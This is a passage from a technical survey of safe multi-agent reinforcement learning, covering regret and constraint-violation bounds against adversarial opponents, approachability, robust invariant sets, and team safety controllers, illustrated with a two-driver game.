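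One obstacle is computing time. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, study two-player zero-sum games. An algorithm that controls both players can find an approximate equilibrium in a number of episodes that grows only with the sum of their action counts. Playing well against an opponent the algorithm does not control is much harder. The paper constructs a game with two states and two actions per player in which any polynomial-time algorithm with sublinear regret would also solve the problem of learning parity with noise. That problem is to find a hidden subset of bits from examples that state, with occasional errors, whether the bits in the subset add up to an odd or an even number. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that it has no fast solution. The hardness result holds even though the opponent only changes its policy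 between episodes and does not react to the learner.

A learner can also lack the necessary data. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) studies a learner that sees the opponent's actions but not the policy behind them. Over K episodes of H steps, the learner's regret can be of order min(K, 2ᴴ), even if the number of states and actions stays constant and the opponent never changes its policy. The opponent only needs to remember the episode's earlier steps. For example, it could reward the learner at the end only for playing one secret sequence of H actions. With two actions and thirty steps, there are about a billion sequences, and a failed attempt reveals almost nothing about the right one.

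Even if the opponent has no memory and draws one of H memoryless policies at random in each episode, the lower bound on regret is still of order min(K, 2ᴴ)/H. If the opponent reveals its policy after every episode, the learner can read off the secret sequence, and Liu and colleagues prove that regret then grows only like √K against the best memoryless policy. Computation remains hard, however, even if the learner knows the game and the opponent's short list of policies. The independent learners of Jordan and colleagues have even less information, since they see neither the policies nor the actions of others.

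When agents see only part of the state, a learner can fail to reach even the weakest target, its max-min value, which is the reward it could secure against the worst possible opponent. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) gives an example in which each player sees only its own observations and actions, and regret against this value over k episodes is of order min(2ᴸ, k), where L measures the size of the game. The opponent in this example plays one fixed policy that the learner knows, and the learner lacks only the probabilities that link observations to hidden states. If the players can see everyone's observations and actions after each episode, and their combined observations carry enough information about the hidden state, an algorithm achieves regret of order √k against the max-min value.

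These three papers study reward, and their theorems include no cost limit. A learner that already knows a safe policy can play it and accept the regret. But the theorems matter for safety if the learner has to discover its safest policy from experience. Replacing reward with negative cost in the partial-observation example gives a game in which a worst-case safe policy exists, but the learner may exceed the limit for exponentially many episodes before finding one.

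### Restrictions that restore both goals

#### A weaker comparison

*Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) traces how the impossibility result led researchers to compare the learner only with policies that meet the limit in every round. Low regret and low violation are then both possible in one-state problems with convex losses and constraints. One algorithm, by Anderson and colleagues, can achieve regret of order T^(5/8) and violation of order T^(3/4) without a Slater condition. Ignoring constants, this gives an average regret of 0.006 and an average violation of 0.03 per round over a million rounds. The learner must see the constraint functions after each round, so it knows how far its other options would have exceeded the limit.

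This comparison can be very easy to meet. A single encounter in which driver two is certain to go fast removes every policy with p above 1/2 from the set. Driver one can then match the best remaining policy by playing p = 1/2 from the start, without learning anything. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) proposes a compromise in which the comparison policy must meet the limit over shorter windows of rounds.

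Another option is to keep the best average-feasible policy as the reference but aim for only a fraction of its reward. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, explain where the usual fraction, ρ/(1 + ρ), comes from. Suppose that one policy has a slack of at least ρ in every round and that no policy exceeds the limit by more than 1. Playing the best policy with probability ρ/(1 + ρ) and the policy with slack otherwise exceeds the limit by at most

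ρ/(1 + ρ) × 1 − 1/(1 + ρ) × ρ = 0.

The mixture therefore meets the limit in every round. If the drivers' constraint is rescaled to 2pq − 1 ≤ 0, going slow has a slack of 1 and the fraction is 1/2. If driver two goes fast half the time, driver one is then guaranteed only about 0.5 per encounter, while calibrated forecasts can secure 0.75.

#### Constraints that change only a little

The main result of Stradi and colleagues keeps the full comparison but measures how much the constraints change. It applies to a multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among a few options with no states. Their quantity C adds up, over all rounds, the distance between the options' current expected costs and the best-fitting fixed set of costs.

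If the learner sees the costs and losses of all options after each round, both regret and hard violation are of order √T + C. If it sees only the cost and loss of the option it chose, the violation bound is the same but the regret bound rises to √T + C√T. The learner does not need to know C in advance.

Suppose driver two's probability of going fast drifts from 0.4 to 0.6 over the first thousand encounters and then stays there, so C is about 100. Over a million encounters, ignoring constants and logarithms, the violation bound is about 0.001 per encounter. The regret bound is equally small if driver one sees the costs and losses of both options, but about 0.1 if it sees only those of the option it chose. If driver two instead swings between 0.4 and 0.6 throughout, C is 100,000 and the violation bound rises to 0.1 per encounter. If driver one sees only the costs and losses of the option it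 chose, the regret bound is then larger than any possible loss.

These bounds are useful when the other agent's policy soon stabilizes. But the learner's algorithm cannot make that happen, and C is known only in hindsight.

#### Rewards that change while costs stay put

The strongest safety guarantees apply when an adversary controls only the rewards. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) studies a CMDP in which the losses can change arbitrarily from episode to episode, the transition rule is unknown but fixed, and each episode's costs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It measures hard violation, which does not let safe episodes offset unsafe ones, because avoiding a later collision does not undo the damage from an earlier one.

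The guarantees depend on what the learner knows at the start. If a feasible policy exists, regret and hard violation can both be sublinear. If some policy has positive slack but the learner does not know it, total hard violation can stay below a constant independent of the number of episodes. If the learner knows such a policy and its expected costs, it can satisfy the limits in every episode with high probability.

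To stay safe in every episode, the learner mixes policies. Suppose the limit is 0.5, the known policy costs at most 0.2, and a promising new policy might cost as much as 0.8. The learner flips a coin before the episode and plays each policy with probability 1/2, for an expected cost of at most

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

As the learner's estimates improve, the range of possible costs narrows and it can play good policies more often. The guarantee applies to the expected cost calculated before the coin flip. If the coin selects the new policy, the expected cost of that episode may be 0.8.

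Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, determine how much reward this safety costs. Let d be the slack of the known policy and ρ the largest slack that any policy has. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a slack of at least ρ/2, mixing in the known policy to stay safe, and then uses the policy it finds as its new baseline. With high probability it satisfies the limits in every episode, with regret of order

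√T/ρ + 1/(dρ)

up to logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. They also prove that no algorithm that stays safe in every episode can do better in T, d and ρ. With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.5 and a million episodes, the formula gives about 2,200. Keeping the original baseline throughout would give a bound of order √T/d, or 100,000.

### Why a co-learner changes the costs as well

Some competitors fit this last class. For example, two couriers who work in different cities and compete for the same bonus affect each other's rewards but not each other's collisions. Agents that share an environment usually also affect each other's costs and transitions. Bai and colleagues note that results for adversarial rewards do not carry over directly to Markov games, because an opponent in a Markov game can affect both rewards and transitions.

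The private-reward version reverses what these theorems allow, because driver two affects only driver one's cost. An outdated estimate can then mislead driver one for a long time. Suppose driver two goes fast in 40% of the first 10,000 encounters and in all later ones. If driver one always goes fast, its overall average cost stays at or below 1/2 for the next 2,000 encounters, even though every one of them incurs the cost. A safety margin around the estimate makes driver one react earlier, but the margin shrinks as data accumulate, and the statistics behind it assume that old and new encounters come from the same distribution.

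Driver one can avoid this risk by going fast with probability 1/2 in every encounter. Its expected cost is then q/2, which never exceeds the limit of 1/2, however driver two adapts. Its reward is 1/2 per encounter, so its regret can be as high as T/2. This policy therefore guarantees sublinear violation but not sublinear regret, which is consistent with the theorem of Mannor and colleagues that no policy can guarantee both.

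## Guarantees that hold whatever the other agents do

Driver one can follow its policy of going fast in half of its encounters without predicting what driver two will do, exchanging messages or agreeing on algorithms. In larger games, such a policy may be hard to find, may earn much less reward or may not exist, depending on what the other agents can do.

### A test for worst-case safety

Suppose agent i must commit to a policy first, and the other agents then choose whatever raises the cost most. The lowest expected cost that agent i can secure is

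v = min over πᵢ of max over π₋ᵢ of C(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

A worst-case safe policy exists exactly when v ≤ d, whatever the other agents' motives. Once agent i commits to πᵢ, the other agents together face a single-agent decision problem. A deterministic joint policy attains the maximum cost in that problem. Because this policy splits into one policy per agent, the opponents cannot raise the cost further by sharing randomness. Opponents that learn only move among policies already covered by the maximum that defines v.

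In a one-step game, agent i looks for action probabilities that satisfy

Σ πᵢ(aᵢ) c(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≤ d for every a₋ᵢ,

where the sum runs over its own actions. For driver one, this gives 0 ≤ 1/2 if driver two goes slow and p ≤ 1/2 if driver two goes fast. In a Markov game, the test amounts to solving the zero-sum cost game that Feng and colleagues use to measure an agent's slack.

### What caution costs two drivers

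In the private-reward version, the best worst-case safe policy is p = 1/2, which earns 0.5. At the equilibrium where both drivers hold back equally, each earns 0.707, so refusing to rely on driver two lowers driver one's reward by 29%. If both drivers are this cautious, the expected cost is 0.25, half of what the limit allows. Driver one could use the rest only by trusting driver two to stay at 1/2, in which case it could always go fast.

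Driver one gives up a good deal of reward by being cautious when driver two is restrained, but none when driver two is selfish. A selfish driver two always goes fast, and p = 1/2 is then driver one's best feasible reply anyway. Driver one's caution also lets driver two always go fast, earn 1 and remain within the limit.

A cautious driver gives up a larger share of the reward when the limit is tighter. If pq may not exceed d, the cautious driver earns d, while each driver at the equal equilibrium earns √d. At d = 0.01, the cautious driver earns 0.01 instead of 0.1, and two cautious drivers incur only a hundredth of the permitted cost. In the common-reward version with the original limit, however, going slow is worst-case safe and two slow drivers earn 3. The best feasible policy earns 3.09, so caution lowers their reward by less than 3%.

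### Steering an average

An agent has more freedom if the limit applies to its average cost over many rounds. David Blackwell developed the theory for this case in *An Analog of the Minimax Theorem for Vector Payoffs* (1956). Each round of a repeated game produces several numbers, such as a reward and two costs, and the agent wants their running averages to end up in a target set. The set is approachable if the agent has a strategy that brings the averages arbitrarily close to it, with probability 1, whatever the opponent does.

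For a closed convex target set, Blackwell's condition requires that for every mixture of the opponent's actions, the agent has a mixture that puts the expected result in the set. The agent does not need to know the opponent's mixture in advance. Whenever the average result lies outside the set, the agent finds the nearest point of the set and plays a mixture that pushes the average toward that point whatever the opponent does. The distance to the set shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. While the average is inside the set, the agent can play any action.

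With a single cost limit, the condition holds exactly when a worst-case safe policy exists, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. But steering lets the agent use slack that a fixed policy would leave unused. Suppose driver one goes fast with probability 0.707 while the average cost so far is below 1/2, and otherwise goes slow. The total cost then never exceeds half the number of encounters by more than 1/2, whatever driver two does. If driver two follows the same rule, both earn close to 0.707 in the long run. If driver two always goes fast, driver one earns about 0.5, as much as it would with the fixed cautious policy.

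This rule limits only the average cost. If driver two goes slow in 10,000 encounters, driver one builds up a slack of 5,000. If driver two then always goes fast, driver one would continue at 0.707 for about 24,000 encounters, each with an expected cost above the limit.

Approachability also covers some cases with several limits where no single policy is safe. In the narrow-road example, no fixed probability a of swerving left keeps both a(1 − b) and (1 − a)b within 0.3 for every b. Blackwell's condition still holds, because replying to each b with a = b keeps both within 0.3. If the average first cost so far exceeds 0.3 by x and the average second cost by y, driver one should swerve left with probability y/(x + y). In any single encounter, however, an opponent who knows a can raise one of the two expected costs to at least 0.5.

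The target can also include reward, but driver one cannot guarantee a reward above 0.5 while meeting the cost limit, because driver two may always go fast. The target can be higher if it depends on driver two's observed behaviour. For example, Mannor and colleagues' guarantee is 1 − q/2, where q is the share of encounters in which driver two goes fast.

Blackwell's theorem extends to episodic Markov games if one treats each deterministic policy as a single action. The number of these actions grows exponentially with the number of states, so practical methods use the structure of the states instead.

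### States from which an agent can stay safe

Many engineering methods replace the limit on expected cost with the stricter rule that the system must never enter a forbidden state. An agent then has to look ahead, because a forbidden state can become unavoidable while the current state is still permitted.

Suppose a robot approaches a line that it must not cross. At each step, the robot can reduce its speed by 2 metres per step, and another agent also changes the robot's speed. The robot then moves forward at the new speed, which cannot fall below zero. If the robot starts at 3 metres per step and brakes as hard as it can, its stopping distance depends on the other agent.

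| What the other agent does | Speed after each step | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces the speed by 1 | 0 | 0 metres |
| Nothing | 1, 0 | 1 metre |
| Increases the speed by 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 3 metres |
| Increases the speed by 2 | 3, 3, 3, … | No distance is enough |

When the robot is 2 metres from the line it must not cross, it has broken no rule, but an opponent who can add 1 to its speed can force it across. A robust invariant set contains only states from which the agent can keep the system inside the set forever, whatever the opponent does. The largest such set that satisfies the safety constraint contains every state from which the agent can guarantee lasting safety.

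Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, compute this set for zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions and deterministic dynamics. A function h(x) is nonnegative in permitted states, and here it could be the distance to the line. If f(x, u, a) is the state that follows when the agent plays u and the opponent plays a, the safety value of state x satisfies

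W(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of min over a of W(f(x, u, a)) }.

W(x) is the lowest value h reaches from x onward if both sides play optimally. The largest robust invariant set consists of all states with W(x) ≥ 0. Since the minimum over a comes after the choice of u, the calculation assumes that the opponent sees the agent's action before replying.

Their method, dual policy iteration, improves two policies together. The safety policy ignores reward and only tries to raise the safety value. The task policy pursues reward where this is safe. The method repeats four steps:

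1. Calculate the safety policy's safety value against the worst opponent.
2. In each state, switch the safety policy to the action with the highest worst-case safety value. The method may repeat these two steps several times before going on.
3. In states from which the safety policy can stay safe, choose the task policy with the best worst-case reward, using only actions that keep the system safe against every reply.
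4. In all other states, copy the safety policy, since pursuing reward there makes little sense.

Li and colleagues slightly discount the future in the safety calculation to prove convergence, which gives the equation a single solution. The safety values never fall from one iteration to the next, so the known safe set never shrinks. Both policies converge to their optimal versions if at least one state allows lasting safety.

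Every intermediate task policy also keeps the system inside the safe set known at that point. If the system starts in that set, the method provides safety during learning as well as worst-case safety. But the calculation requires knowing the dynamics and every action available to the opponent, so it is closer to planning than to learning from experience.

The stricter rule also requires giving up more reward for safety. If the two drivers must never both go fast, the only policy that is safe in the worst case is p = 0. In the private-reward version, driver one then earns nothing, compared with 0.5 under the limit on expected cost.

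For larger problems, Li and colleagues replace the exact calculations with neural networks, including one that attacks safety and another that attacks reward. They tested this version, called DRAC, on a cart that balances a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker, with five random seeds each. Only DRAC and a variant without the reward attacker stayed safe both with and without attacks. Two standard safe-learning methods stayed safe only without attacks. These results support the approach, but the convergence proof does not cover the neural networks. The tests also used only attackers that DRAC itself had learned, so a stronger attacker might have exposed weaknesses that these did not.

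### Learning which actions are safe

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) studies a learner that knows neither the dynamics nor which states are dangerous. The paper mainly treats a single agent but extends the method to two-player zero-sum games. Each state has an unknown cost between 0 and 1, and the learner's hard violation is the sum, over all steps, of any amount by which the cost exceeds the limit.

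The method works backward from the end of an episode. A state is potentially unsafe if, for every action of the learner, the opponent has a reply with any chance, however small, of leading to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state. An action is safe if no reply to it can lead to such a state.

At first, the learner treats every state and action as safe. It records the states that follow each pair of actions and estimates their costs. Before each episode, it recalculates the safe actions from these records and solves a zero-sum game in which unsafe actions have a payoff of minus infinity. With S states, A and B actions for the two players, and episodes of H steps, the total violation over T steps is of order

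√(ST) + S²ABH²,

up to logarithms. The first term comes from errors in the cost estimates, which shrink as the learner revisits a state. The second comes from surprises, in which a pair of actions leads to a state that the learner has not yet seen follow it. There can be at most S²ABH surprises, and each can spoil at most one episode of H steps.

With ten states, two actions per player and ten steps per episode, the surprise term is 40,000. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound is about 0.043 per step, and almost all of it comes from the surprise term.

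The violation bound holds even if the opponent adapts, because the learner records what can happen instead of how often it happens. An opponent may hold back a dangerous action for a million steps, but the learner needs to see each possible consequence only once.

The guarantee does not ensure safety during learning, because the learner discovers some dangers by encountering them. It also requires the learner to observe the opponent's actions and to start each episode in a state from which a safe policy exists. Xiong and colleagues prove that a single learner cannot keep regret low without some constraint violation of order √(ST).

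Their regret bound, of order H³√(SABT), is consistent with the impossibility result for achieving both low regret and low violation, because it compares the learner with the reward it could secure against the worst opponent rather than with the best policy in hindsight. In the two-driver game with a ban on both going fast, that reward is 0, so a driver who always goes slow has no regret.

### Constructions that need the other agents' consent

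The bounds of Ding and colleagues look similar and also apply to a two-player zero-sum game with unknown dynamics. Each player moves through its own states, but the reward and a shared limit on the sum of their expected costs link the two players. The bounds on total violation and regret grow in proportion to √T over T episodes. The reward may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, but the costs must come from a fixed distribution. The violation measure allows safe episodes to offset unsafe ones.

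In this theorem, however, the opponent does not choose its policy independently, because one algorithm updates both players and a common Lagrange multiplier. Ding and colleagues describe the players as competing for reward but working together against violations, so both give up reward when the total cost is too high. They assume only that some joint policy satisfies the constraint with slack, not that either player can ensure this alone.

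Suppose two factories each run a polluting machine, with probabilities p and q, and p + q may not exceed 1/2. If factory two always runs its machine, the total is at least 1 even if factory one shuts down. The multiplier would keep rising, but only factory one would respond to it. The theorem therefore guarantees that violations vanish on average only when both factories follow the algorithm, so it does not provide worst-case safety.

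#### Invariant sets for a team

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) adapts dual policy iteration to teams with a common reward. It again assumes deterministic dynamics, and the exact method requires a known model. The team looks for a controlled invariant set, which contains states from which its members can stay safe by acting together. In the braking example, the state where a robot is right next to the line at speed 3 is in this set if its teammate reliably helps it brake.

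With the team's set, each agent may choose any action that keeps the next state in the set, given the others' actions. A robust invariant set requires each agent's action to be safe whatever the others do. The team's set can therefore be larger and allow higher reward, but its guarantee no longer holds if a teammate stops choosing actions that keep the state in the set.

The agents update one after another, so they don't have to search through all joint actions, but they may miss part of the largest safe set. Suppose two robots carry a load that falls unless both grip it. If both start with a safety policy of letting go, neither can save the load by gripping alone, so the method may classify the state as unsafe.

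Li and Azizan prove that the safety policies converge to a joint policy that no agent can make safer alone, and that the task policies converge to a constrained Nash equilibrium within the resulting safe set. They report that MADAC, a neural-network version that the proof does not cover, earned more reward with fewer violations than existing methods on standard benchmarks.

#### A controller in every robot

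*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates learning from safety. In its method, HMM, a neural network gives each robot a new waypoint every eight steps, and a fixed controller turns the route to the waypoint into movements that respect the distance limits. The controller removes the part of the desired movement that would break a limit, compensates for the motion of nearby objects, and corrects small numerical errors. It needs a model of the robot's own dynamics but no training, so the limits apply from the first training episode.

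Their safety theorem requires every robot to run this controller and start in a safe position. It also assumes continuous time and accurate knowledge of the neighbours' positions and velocities. Mathematically, each robot treats its neighbours' motion as a disturbance that it can measure and cancel. The controller can still fail next to an uncooperative robot, because a robot with limited brakes cannot cancel every movement. The safety margin also depends on the closing speed, so exact compensation would require the neighbour's acceleration, which the robot cannot determine from the neighbour's current position and velocity.

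The controller's braking distance between two robots relies on both of them braking. If their closing speed is 4 metres per second and each can brake at 2 metres per second squared, the margin allows 4²/(2 × 4) = 2 metres for braking. If one robot keeps its speed, the other needs 4 metres.

In six simulated tasks with ground vehicles and drones, between 98.6% and 99.9% of the robots stayed safe for a whole run. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to discrete time steps, imperfect observations, situations with too many limits at once, and each robot considering only its nearest neighbours. Policies trained with three robots also stayed almost perfectly safe with up to 21 robots or obstacles. Every robot ran the controller in these tests, so the results don't show how well one robot running it can protect itself among robots that don't.

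### Too cautious, or impossible

Experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that poor planning explains some of the performance loss usually blamed on the caution of worst-case policies. They say that control-based methods in general often cause inefficient detours and deadlocks. In one drone task, the safety controller with a simple rule for reaching the goal kept 99.6% of the drones safe, but only 43% arrived. With learned waypoints, 99.8% stayed safe and 94% arrived. Better planning cannot remove the loss in the two-driver game, however, where driver one gives up reward because it does not know what driver two will do.

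A more basic objection is that a safe policy may not exist, as in the push game, where agent 1 has no influence on its own cost. One reply is to protect only against what the other agents are physically able to do. If driver two's car can go fast in at most a share m of encounters, driver one is safe going fast with any probability p up to 1/(2m), or with any p if m is at most 1/2. For m = 0.8, driver one can go fast 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. In the push game, agent 1 is safe if agent 2 can push in at most one step in nine.

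Such a bound must describe what the other agent is capable of, because its habits can change. Bounds that make a problem solvable may also assume too weak an opponent for encounters between equals. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the attacker could push the cart with at most half the force of the agent's own motor, and its range of control over the racing car was a quarter of the agent's. Two identical machines are equally strong, and in the braking example, an opponent as strong as the robot's brakes makes every start unsafe if the robot is already moving.

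If the agents' capabilities are too large, someone can restrict them from outside. Suppose a device that the drivers cannot remove caps each driver's probability of going fast at 0.707. The expected cost then never exceeds 1/2, whatever the drivers want or learn. Two selfish drivers will both go fast as often as the device allows and earn 0.707 each. This is now an ordinary Nash equilibrium, so neither driver gains by deviating, and it gives the same even split that equal multipliers select. Caps of 1 and 0.5 would be just as safe but would restrict only one driver.

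The controller in HMM could serve the same purpose. Its proof holds for any desired movement, so the waypoints could come from planners that pursue only their own rewards, as long as their owners cannot switch the controller off. But enforcement has to cover every agent. If driver two removes its device and always goes fast, driver one can restore the limit only by slowing to 1/2.
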